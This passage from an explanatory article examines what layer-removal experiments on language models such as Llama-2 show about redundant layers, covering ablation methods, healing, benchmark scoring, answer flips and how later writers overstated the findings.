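# What layer-removal experiments can and cannot show about redundant layers in language models

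## What does removing a layer involve, and what would "does nothing" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers, usually a few dozen. The layers share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Layer removal means deleting one or more whole layers from a trained model, so that the output of the layer before the gap goes straight to the next remaining layer. Some papers call this layer pruning or depth pruning. Engineers do it to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and researchers do it to find out what the layers are for.

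In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted up to roughly half of the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, before its score on question-answering tests collapsed. Whether such results show that the deleted layers did nothing, as people often conclude, depends on what a layer adds, what changes when it is gone, and what the tests measure.

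### From text to logits

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Every layer then adds to each vector. A layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP, or feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it produces 32,000 logits at each position. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit for "Lyon", then "Paris" is e^3, or about 20, times as probable.

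Write x(l) for the vector that enters layer l, and f for whatever the layer computes from it. Then:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

So a layer adds to its input and does not replace it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, follow common usage in calling the running vector the residual stream, and they split each layer's addition into an attention term and an MLP term. For a model with three layers, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the steps add up to:

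x(3) = x(0) + f0(x(0)) + f1(x(1)) + f2(x(2))

The final vector is the token's starting vector, x(0), plus one contribution from each layer, for a total of 81 terms in Llama-2-70B. Gromov and colleagues point out that these terms are not independent, so removing one could matter even though there are so many. If every layer worked from x(0) alone, removing one would leave the other contributions unchanged. But layer 2 works from x(2), which already contains layer 1's contribution, so what layer 2 adds depends on what layer 1 added.

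### What deletion rewires

Delete layer 1 from the three-layer model and the final vector becomes:

x(0) + f0(x(0)) + f2(x(1))

The term f1(x(1)) is gone, and layer 2 now receives x(1) instead of the x(2) it received throughout training. In a deeper model, every layer after the gap also receives a different vector from the usual one. For this reason, Gromov and colleagues expected removing an early layer to do more harm than removing a late one. They also expected cutting one run of neighbouring layers to be safer than cutting every other layer, because it creates a single mismatch rather than one at each gap.

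Many experiments follow removal with healing, a short round of training meant to repair the mismatch. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, depending on the model. This training also changes how the remaining layers compute, so a healed model differs from the original by more than the missing layers.

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero but keeps every layer in place, so each layer still takes its input from the same depth as before. Results from weight pruning therefore may not hold for layer removal.

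### Deletion as a kind of ablation

Researchers often leave the layer in place and overwrite its output, which they call ablation. If they overwrite it with zero, then x(2) = x(1), and the arithmetic is the same as for deletion. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe their layer removals as zero ablations. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes skipping a layer as setting the next state equal to the previous one and running the later layers normally. An experimenter can also ablate only the attention part or only the MLP part, while the other still runs.

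Other ablations put something in the layer's place. Here is what they do to layer 1 of the three-layer model:

| Intervention | What layer 2 receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion, or zero ablation | x(1) with nothing added |
| Mean ablation | x(1) plus layer 1's average output over a set of reference texts |
| Resample ablation | x(1) plus the output layer 1 gave on a different text |
| Optimal ablation | x(1) plus the one fixed vector that does the least damage |

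The choice of removal method can matter a lot. Suppose a layer adds the same vector whatever the text. That vector carries no information about the text, but the later layers were trained with it present. Mean ablation would replace the vector with itself and change nothing, while deletion would remove it and might seriously harm the model's performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, not a neutral one. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task can give later, relevant parts inputs unlike those they normally get.

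Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage: the loss of information about the input text, and the false or incoherent information that the replacement value introduces, which they call spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". The components they ablated were MLPs and attention heads, which are parallel units inside the attention part of a layer. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from the zero rather than from the missing information. Optimal ablation caused 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

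This evidence comes from one task in one small model, and the components were smaller than whole layers, but it supports the layer-removal experiments. Li and Janson prove that replacing a component's output with the best fixed vector never hurts performance more than replacing it with zero, on the texts used to pick the vector. So if deleting a layer does little harm on those texts, optimal ablation would also do little harm, and a lenient choice of ablation can't explain the result. Any weakness is more likely to be in what the experimenters measure afterwards.

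### Measuring the damage

The most direct measure is next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, and lower is better. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the average loss is again about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely tokens each time. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, warn against comparing perplexities between models that cut text into tokens differently. Removing a layer doesn't change how text is cut into tokens, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons of a model before and after removal.

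KL divergence measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's. It is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, and it doesn't depend on which token actually came next. If the original model gave two tokens 0.5 each and the changed model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

Most headline results, though, are scores on question-answering tests, which can be marked in two ways. Likelihood scoring works on multiple-choice questions and doesn't require the model to generate any text. For each option, the evaluation program adds up the log probabilities of the option's tokens, given the question and the option's earlier tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) gives an invented example in which the question is "What is gravity?" The model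 scores a point because it gives the correct option, "Downward force on objects", a probability of 0.9 and "What makes the sun rise" a probability of 0.1.

In generation scoring, the model writes an answer and the evaluation program compares it with a reference. On the same question, the model has to produce "Downward", then "force", "on" and "objects", and then stop. At each step, it takes its own earlier tokens as input.

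Small changes in test format change these scores even when the model is unchanged. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, an open model, on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions. It got 50.1% when they scored the text of each answer, and 72.4% when they listed the options in the prompt and scored the letters A to D. Scores from before and after a layer is removed are comparable only if the format is the same.

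There is decent evidence that multiple-choice and written scores usually agree. Hangya and colleagues compared both versions of the same tests on eight models throughout training. The average correlation was 0.71 for school mathematics and 0.87 for trivia. But those models were intact, so the results don't show whether the scores still agree after layers are removed.

### Five claims behind one score

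If a model scores 68% on a multiple-choice test both with and without a particular layer, at least five different facts about the layer could explain the unchanged score.

The layer's output may be close to zero, whatever the text. In that case, deleting the layer should leave every measure almost unchanged on every text, even without healing. The output should also be small when measured directly.

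A layer's output may also be large but unused, because nothing later in the model depends on it. Deleting the layer would then change the residual stream but not the logits, whatever the text. Swapping in the layer's output from another text wouldn't change the logits either. Complete disuse is probably rare. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied divides the final vector by its overall size before computing logits, so even an otherwise unused output changes the scale of the rest of the vector.

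People ordinarily say a layer "does nothing" when its output is near zero or goes unused. But the same 68% can come from a layer that does real work.

The layer may matter only for inputs that the test leaves out. A layer that the model needs for long division would seem to do nothing on a trivia quiz. If so, removing it would leave scores on the tested material unchanged but clearly lower them elsewhere. A small average effect could also hide a few large ones. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found such a difference between the average and the worst case in GPT-2 Medium after overwriting one layer with a copy of another. For the most interchangeable pair of layers, the mean KL divergence over 100 prompts was 0.036, but the maximum was 0.25, about seven times as large. These figures don't carry over to deletion, because the layer was replaced rather than removed. Which layers look redundant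 also depends on the measure. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, cites work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen language models in which the set of redundant-looking layers changed substantially with the objective used to rank them.

The layer may also matter but have a substitute, another layer that can do the same job when it is removed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosophy of causation: Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and it breaks. Either throw alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered. If layers work the same way, deleting one should reduce performance only a little, while deleting it together with its substitute should reduce performance a lot.

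The substitute may be active all along, or it may compensate only after the first layer is removed, as McGrath and colleagues observed between attention layers. According to Mueller, nobody had demonstrated the first possibility in a large language model as of 2024, and parts with similar effects usually each contribute something measurable.

In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly how much one component can make up for the loss of another, using attention heads rather than whole layers. They silenced one head, rescaled another in the same layer, and recorded what fraction of the damage this undid. With the best available substitute, the fraction averaged 0.27 in a Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and 0.44 in one with 14 billion. A head can therefore have a real effect and still be partly replaceable. Because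 the experimenters picked the best scaling for each input, the figures show how much a substitute could make up for, which may be more than it does without their intervention.

Lastly, the layer may do something that no other part of the model does at the time of removal, but that the remaining layers can learn to do, or to do without, in a short round of training (healing). In that case, performance should drop straight after removal and recover after healing. Gromov and colleagues saw this when they removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B, keeping only the last. Accuracy fell quickly towards chance, and healing raised it to about the level they got by selecting layers more carefully.

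It therefore matters whether the experimenters measured the score before or after healing. If the 68% comes from a healed model, all five explanations remain possible. If it comes from an unhealed model, the score did not depend on retraining, but the layer may still do work that the test misses and that retraining could restore.

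## What did the layer-removal experiments find and claim?

Two teams posted layer-removal experiments in March 2024. Researchers still cite both for the view that the middle-to-late layers of language models are the most redundant, as in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (September 2026). Gromov and colleagues ran the larger study and revised it before presenting it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a similar method on fewer models, mostly without healing. All the models in both papers date from 2023.

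### Choosing which layers to cut

Gromov and colleagues start from the running sum in the residual stream. For a block of n layers, it gives:

x(l+n) = x(l) + everything that layers l to l+n−1 added

If those additions are small compared with x(l), the two vectors are nearly equal. If those n layers are deleted, layer l+n receives x(l), which is close to what it would have received otherwise, so the rest of the model should compute much the same thing as before. This is most likely to hold deep in the model, where the residual stream has already grown large and each new addition is small by comparison. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) proves that growth for the usual design, in which each layer normalises its input before working on it.

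The argument has a gap, because later layers may rely on exactly the small part that changed. But it gives a cheap way to pick layers. All it needs is a measure of how far the residual stream turns between two depths, and the team used the angle between the two vectors:

d = arccos(c) / π

Here c is the cosine similarity. The distance d is 0 when the vectors point the same way (c = 1), 0.5 when they are perpendicular (c = 0) and 1 when they point in opposite directions (c = −1). A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. The team measured the angle only at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector depends on the whole text.

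The procedure is then short:

1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. Run sample texts through the intact model. For every possible starting layer l, find the average distance between x(l) and x(l+n).
3. Take the starting layer with the smallest distance, and delete it together with the n−1 layers after it.
4. Heal the model, if wanted.

Suppose n is 20 and the smallest distance in an 80-layer model is between the inputs to layers 50 and 70. The method removes layers 50 to 69, so layer 70 now receives x(50).

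Steps 1 to 3 don't use test scores. That makes the results more convincing, because the team did not search for deletions that happen to have little effect on a particular test's scores.

For healing, the team used QLoRA, a training method that saves memory. It stores the model's existing weights at low precision (4 bits each), freezes them, and trains small extra matrices whose product is added to the frozen ones. The "rank" sets the size of the extra matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-2 addition to it has 16,384. The team added these matrices only to the MLP parts and trained for 5,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Each step used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, which gives the totals of 164 and 328 million tokens. Every experiment fitted on a single graphics processor.

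The default healing rank was 64, but where healing at that rank clearly did harm, the team tried other ranks and kept the one with the best MMLU accuracy. They used rank 2 for Llama-2-7B, rank 4 for Mistral-7B and rank 8 for Llama-2-70B. So for three of the seven models, the healed MMLU scores come from ranks chosen using MMLU. This probably matters little, since the curves had a similar shape at every rank they tried.

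### A plateau, then a cliff

The seven models ranged from 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

As the team removed more layers, accuracy stayed roughly flat and then dropped steeply to chance. The position of the drop varied a good deal between models:

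| Model | Layers when intact | Share removed when MMLU falls to chance | Roughly how many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22, 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen (7B, 14B) | 32, 40 | 20% | 6, 8 |

The well-known "up to half" figure therefore applies to Llama-2, while the limit for Qwen was a fifth of the layers. Gromov's team suggested that bigger models may tolerate more removal because they have more layers, or because smaller models train on more data relative to their size and so have less spare capacity. They found Qwen unusual in that some of its early layers also barely changed the direction of the residual stream, which may explain why the similarity method worked less well on it.

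The plateau is a solid finding. It also appeared on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. In Llama-2-13B, it persisted across changes to the number and order of worked examples in the prompt, and to the random seed used in healing. Healing did not create the plateau, since Gromov and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B kept its score almost up to the drop even without this retraining. Healing brought only modest gains on MMLU but mattered more on BoolQ.

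The angular distances also matched the argument's prediction and were smallest across deep blocks of layers. Blocks containing the last layer were the exception, with distances at or near the maximum. The team concluded that one should never delete the last layer.

Healing did matter when the team simply cut the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B. They took the model's recovery as strong evidence that healing repairs the join and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. The small amount of training supports this interpretation. Healing used 328 million tokens, about 0.016% of the more than 2 trillion that Llama-2 was originally trained on. A model is unlikely to relearn 57 subjects from so little web text with most of its weights frozen. But repairing the join may include relearning some of what the missing layers computed, such as how to turn the residual stream into a form the last layer can use.

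### Loss and reasoning in the same paper

The team also measured next-token loss on C4 text not used for healing. They divided each model's loss by the loss from giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so a value of 1 means the model does no better than guessing uniformly at random.

Before healing, this loss jumped towards 1 at about the point where MMLU accuracy fell to chance. After healing, it rose slowly and roughly linearly as more layers were removed, even in the region where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A healed model could therefore predict web text nearly as well as the original while doing no better than chance on MMLU.

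The team left open why healing removes the jump in one measure but not the other. Part of the reason may be that they healed the models on C4 and then measured loss on C4, so healing trained the models on the same kind of prediction that the loss measures.

The loss results suggest that removing layers does some harm even on the MMLU plateau. Removing a few layers seems to leave MMLU accuracy unchanged, but it already raises the loss. This rise looks smaller than it is because the team's scale divides the loss by that of uniform guessing. For Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. A rise of 0.05 on the team's scale would be barely visible on a graph that runs to 1, yet it would add about 0.52 to the loss and multiply perplexity by about 1.7.

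In the first version of the paper, the team asked whether performance on different tasks would degrade at different depths. They partly answered this in the revised version, which added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible ending to a short description. Scores on both fell with any amount of pruning, without a plateau. The team also ran MMLU with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That score stayed level, as it had on ordinary MMLU.

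Test format alone is unlikely to explain these three results, because accuracy fell on HellaSwag, which is multiple choice like MMLU, but held on chain-of-thought MMLU, which requires the model to write, as GSM8K does. The team's explanation was that the deep layers serve reasoning more than they store facts. This fits GSM8K well but HellaSwag less well, since choosing a likely ending takes everyday knowledge as well as inference. Some MMLU questions also need problem-solving, which complicates the explanation further. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) later reported that accuracy on GSM8K's math problems depends strongly on middle and deep layers, which is consistent with the team's explanation.

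### ShortGPT

Men and colleagues, at the company Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, scored each layer separately. Their measure, Block Influence, is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, averaged over the tokens in a sample of books. A layer that leaves the direction of the residual stream unchanged scores 0. They deleted the lowest-scoring layers and, in the main experiments, did no healing.

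They tested four models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 and of Baichuan2, a mainly Chinese model. The method could have picked layers from anywhere, but in Llama-2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, it picked 21 to 29, a single run near the end. It picked the same nine when they ranked layers on MMLU questions instead of books. In Llama-2-13B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 39, it picked 26 to 35. So in practice the two teams removed similar parts of the model.

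Here are some of the published scores, with about a quarter of the model removed:

| Test | Llama-2-7B, intact → cut | Llama-2-13B, intact → cut |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 → 44.0 | 55.0 → 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading) | 71.6 → 74.7 | 82.4 → 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (likely endings) | 71.3 → 53.0 | 74.8 → 66.6 |
| CHID (Chinese idioms) | 41.7 → 24.7 | 47.4 → 36.6 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 18.5 → 11.1 | 22.2 → 17.6 |
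| GSM8K (written mathematics) | 15.7 → 1.6 | 28.9 → 2.4 |

(For Llama-2-13B on MMLU, the text of the paper gives 52.2 after removal instead of 54.7.)

MMLU scores barely changed even without retraining, which confirms the plateau the other team found. HellaSwag scores fell in both models, which also agrees with that team's results. BoolQ scores rose slightly in one model and fell 20 points in the other, which fits the finding that BoolQ depends more on healing. GSM8K scores fell almost to zero.

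Men and colleagues summarise their multiple-choice results by saying that the models kept about 90% of their performance. The two Llama-2 models kept 87.5% and 91.6%, and the two Baichuan2 models kept 86.6% and 87.8%. Each figure is the average score on eleven tests after removal divided by the average before. These percentages call for caution because guessing also earns points. A model that guessed every MMLU answer would still get 55% of Llama-2-7B's score.

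In the March 2024 version, Men and colleagues gave a higher headline figure, 95.69% for Llama-2-7B over thirteen tests, because they had averaged the scores wrongly. Their October 2024 version gave the correct figure, 86.31%, from the same thirteen pairs of scores. In both versions, the score on one of the tests, XSum, fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The model had almost entirely lost the ability to summarise an article, yet the average was still high. The published version gives an XSum score of 11.13 after removal, a much milder loss, and lists XSum separately with the other writing tasks.

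In that version, the team says that removing layers causes a large drop in performance on tasks that require the model to write text. They attribute the drop to accumulated errors, in which each slightly wrong token becomes part of the input for the next one. Their remedy, ShortGPT-gen, keeps every layer but lets prompt tokens skip the low-scoring ones. Each token the model writes still passes through all the layers. This brought GSM8K scores back to 14.7 for Llama-2-7B and 26.9 for Llama-2-13B, close to those of the intact models.

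This result shows that these models can read a mathematics problem fairly well without the "redundant" layers but can't write out a solution without them. Errors may build up as the model writes, or, more simply, the layers may do necessary work at every step of writing. Restoring the layers for the written tokens would fix either problem, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

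Men and colleagues also measured perplexity as they removed layers step by step from a copy of Llama-2-7B with its weights stored at lower precision. With nine of the 32 layers gone, MMLU was 43.35, against 43.17 before, but perplexity had risen from 8.03 to 40.78. This means the model gave the correct next token about a fifth of the probability it had given before, as a geometric average.

They also tested the parts of Llama-2-7B's last layer separately. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, while deleting only its attention part raised it to 7.65 and deleting only its MLP part raised it to 12.35. They suspect that the final MLP acts as part of the step that turns vectors into logits. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports a similar difference across whole models. Removing the attention parts from half the layers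 of Llama-3-70B reduced performance by only 1.8%, whereas removing MLP parts made it collapse. Layers described as redundant may therefore often be redundant only in their attention parts.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, tested a newer model, removing eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then retraining it briefly. When they cut the last eight layers, MMLU fell only from 67.9% to 63.4%, but HellaSwag fell from 59.1% to 40.1%, so the earlier contrast between the two tests held for this model too. When they used Block Influence to choose the eight layers, MMLU fell to 24.2%, which is chance level, and the same happened in two of the other three models they tried. They computed Block Influence from only ten short text samples, which may have hurt its performance. Cutting from the end did better, even though it removes the last layer, which both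 earlier teams had found essential.

### What the authors claimed, and how others retold it

Gromov and colleagues offered two explanations for the plateau. Either current training is "not properly leveraging the parameters in the deeper layers of the network", or "the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge". Only the first comes close to meaning that deep layers do little, and it is a criticism of current training. Under the second, deep layers could still do something other than store knowledge, and the team moved toward this view after getting the GSM8K and HellaSwag results.

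They also made their basic premise more careful. In a 2024 workshop version, they wrote that if removing parameters leaves question-answering scores unchanged, those parameters are "likely not useful for storing knowledge". In the final abstract, they call the weights "not necessary for storing the knowledge needed to answer those questions". A layer can be useful but unnecessary if something else in the model can do its job, which is an objection to the first wording but not the second. The second wording also covers only the knowledge being tested.

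The paper does not always limit its claims to question answering. Its title calls the deeper layers ineffective without qualification, and an appendix to the published version describes the evidence as showing that removing the deepest layers "does not significantly alter the model's performance", which the paper's own GSM8K results contradict.

*ShortGPT*, by Men and colleagues, claims outright that some layers do almost nothing. In their first abstract, they wrote that some layers "play a negligible role in network functionality", and they listed reasoning among the abilities that models with layers removed mostly kept. In the published version, they wrote instead that the layers "contribute minimally", which is hardly weaker, but they also acknowledged that scores on GSM8K fall to nearly zero.

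Readers of the other paper, by Gromov and colleagues, sometimes went further than its evidence. DAIR.AI's academy, which publishes short guides to AI papers, writes in its summary that open models tolerate losing up to half their layers "with only minor degradation" after healing. The summary omits that this finding was limited to question answering and that Qwen and Phi-2 collapsed much earlier. Zhou (2026), in *Layer Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models*, likewise describes minimal degradation in "downstream task performance" and presents the work as challenging the assumption that every layer contributes meaningfully.

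The retelling with the strongest claims is a summary of Gromov and colleagues' paper by the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, which is thanked in the paper's acknowledgements. The institute asks, "what if most of those layers aren't actually doing much?" and compares the cut model to a skyscraper that loses floors 30 to 65 and still "passes every safety inspection you throw at it". But the model failed on GSM8K. The summary also describes the block with the smallest angle as "the layers doing the least work", which presents the premise of the selection method as a finding. It lists multi-step mathematics as an open question, although the revised paper had tested it. It does mention question answering when it states the key result.

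Other writers included the finding's limits. In its account of the paper by Gromov and colleagues, Zyphra, an AI company where one of them worked, restricts the finding to multiple-choice tests. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) states that half the layers can be removed without much effect on MMLU, "but not for math".

Not every strong claim about idle layers comes from these two papers. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) write that many transformer layers "typically contribute very little". They cite a 2025 paper by Sun and colleagues for this, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

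## How can a multiple-choice score hold while a model gets worse?

When Men and colleagues cut nine layers from a copy of Llama-2-7B, its perplexity rose fivefold while its MMLU score stayed the same. Both can happen because a likelihood-scored test records only which listed option the model gives the highest probability, and a model can become much worse at predicting text while still ranking the same option first.

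### Only the order of the options counts

Take a question on which the intact model gives the correct option a log probability of −5 and the best wrong option −7. After layer removal, these fall to −8 and −9:

| | Before | After | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option | −5 | −8 | about 20 times lower |
| Best wrong option | −7 | −9 | about 7 times lower |
| Margin between them | 2 | 1 | |

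The evaluation program marks the question right both times, because −8 is still higher than −9. But the correct answer has become about 20 times (e^3) less likely.

The mark changes only if the margin falls below 0. If removal had lowered both options by 3, or by 30, the margin would have stayed at 2. So damage of any size leaves the score unchanged if it lowers all the options equally.

The missing probability has gone to text that isn't on the list. Suppose a wrong answer that the test doesn't offer has a log probability of −6 before and after layer removal. When writing freely, the model is 2.7 times as likely to give the correct answer as this wrong one before removal, but 7.4 times as likely to give the wrong one afterwards. Anyone who asked the question without a list of options would notice the difference.

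In real models, the probabilities of the options can often shift a lot before the answer changes. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For the chat version of Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong.

Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half of that token's lead. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others when the model changes. The old leader's loss and the new leader's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can be larger than the total variation. The same argument works for options on a list. With a lead of 0.758, the answer cannot change unless at least 37.9%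 of the probability moves.

### Guessing and sampling error

Guessing also makes the score fall less than the model's knowledge does. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses the rest. It scores 60% plus a quarter of 40%, or 70%. If it later knows only 50%, it scores 62.5%, so its score drops by 7.5 points when its knowledge drops by 10.

Subtracting the chance level corrects for this. In the *ShortGPT* results, Llama-2-7B fell from 71.3% to 53.0% on HellaSwag, which has four options and so a chance level of 25%. It kept 74% of its score, but only 60% of the points it had scored above chance.

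If a model already scores at chance on a test, it can get worse without its score dropping. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, removed about a quarter of Llama-2-7B. One of their twelve tests was CMNLI, in which the model gives each pair of Chinese sentences one of three labels. The intact model scored 33.0%, about what guessing would give, and the pruned model scored 34.4%. That 1.4-point rise counts as an improvement in the average over all twelve tests.

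They also measured stability, the share of questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times, with more weight on questions where the intact model was more confident. Stability on CMNLI was only 38.7%. One likely explanation is that the intact model gave nearly every pair the same label, and the cut model gave nearly every pair a different one. About two thirds of the answers would then switch between right and wrong, while accuracy would stay near a third.

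Sampling error is a separate problem. A test uses a limited number of questions, and a different set would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy p on N questions, the standard error is:

√(p(1−p)/N)

The standard error of a 70% score on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so a difference of about a point between two scores may be due to chance. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the error is only about 0.4 points. Sampling error therefore can't explain an MMLU score that stays flat while a dozen or more layers are removed.

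Chance affects scores more on small tests. When Chen and colleagues removed about a quarter of Llama-2-13B, its score on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 51.0% to 64.4%. That test has only 104 questions, so each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The gain was still included in the headline figure, which was that the pruned model kept 95.6% of its performance. Without this test, the figure would be 93.1%.

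*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparing two models on the same questions requires a different calculation. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong count, because the rest don't show which model is better. If the models are equally accurate, each question where they differ is equally likely to favor either one.

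Suppose that on 1,000 questions, 60 answers go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by 2 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.1 points, and the drop would look like noise. But both models answered the same questions, so we can test only the 100 answers that changed. If the models were equally accurate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is only 2.8%, so the drop is probably real. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops of 0.3%.

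Failing to find a drop in accuracy is not evidence that two models are equally accurate, because the test may have too few questions to detect one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates that it takes about 2,164 questions to show that a compressed model is within 2 points of the original on MMLU, and 8,656 to show that it is within 1 point. These figures assume that the true difference is zero and that one model is right and the other wrong on 14% of questions, the typical rate in Singh's data. The full MMLU has enough questions for both.

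### Answers that change in both directions

Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Chen and colleagues removed consecutive layers from Llama-2-7B and counted the changes in which questions it got right. They used RACE, a set of English reading exams for Chinese schools; C3, which tests reading in Chinese; and CHID, which tests Chinese idioms.

| Test | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Accuracy | Marks that changed |
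|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, high school | 305 | 353 | 35.5% → 36.9% | 19% |
| RACE, middle school | 95 | 129 | 33.1% → 35.4% | 16% |
| C3 | 257 | 210 | 43.8% → 41.3% | 26% |
| CHID | 563 | 177 | 41.6% → 22.3% | 37% |

(The paper's main results give 34.7% for high-school RACE after removal, with more changed marks, so these counts seem to come from a slightly different run.)

On the high-school exams, the cut model scored higher than the original. But it got only 938 of the 1,243 questions that the original had got right, a loss of about a quarter. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes reporting the share of all questions that both models get right, which here is 27%. Chen and colleagues found that the original model had separated the options less clearly on questions whose answers changed, and they suspect that the cut model guessed many of these correctly.

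Dutta and colleagues call such changes flips. They repeated Gromov and colleagues' layer-removal experiment on Llama-2-13B, removing more and more of its last layers. MMLU accuracy held at first, but flips increased almost linearly from the start.

It's odd that the gains and losses come so close to cancelling. A wrong answer has to land on the one correct option to become right, while a right answer can change to any of the three others. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the smaller lead that wrong answers have, which makes them easier to change. Most of their evidence comes from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Here is how the numbers work out for one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B's chat model, which originally scored 63.2% on MMLU:

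- The model changed 5.0% of its right answers, which cost it 3.2 points.
- It changed 13.2% of its wrong answers, or 4.9% of all questions. About half of these landed on the correct option, which gained it 2.4 points.
- Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although the model gave a different answer to about 8% of the questions.

When a wrong answer changed, it became the correct one more often than the one time in three expected by chance, because the correct option had often been a close second.

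Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons from public test records of compressed models. The typical share of answers that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The original and compressed models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

A count of flips needs a baseline, though. Kübler and colleagues object that answers also flip when nobody has altered the model, because computers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), storing the weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 8 bits instead of 16 changed 5.0% of its answers. A copy with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8%, against 49.6% for the original, but 15.8% of its answers differed from those of the 8-bit copy. The 16% to 37%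 of marks that changed in Llama-2-7B are well above the 5% that came from almost harmless rounding, although the models and tests differ.

Flips are also a poor measure of harm. Felicio compared two ways of setting weights to zero in Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. Both moved its predictions equally far on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of its top tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points while the other raised it by 4.8.

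Flips are still useful evidence about whether the removed layers did nothing. If a layer's output were close to zero or unused, deleting it would change almost no answers, so when a fifth of the marks change, the layers must have been affecting the answers. But flips don't show that the layers were improving the answers. Adding random noise to a model's weights also flips answers, and in Felicio's data, noise and layer removal flipped similar numbers of top tokens for the same KL divergence.

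### Choosing an answer and writing one

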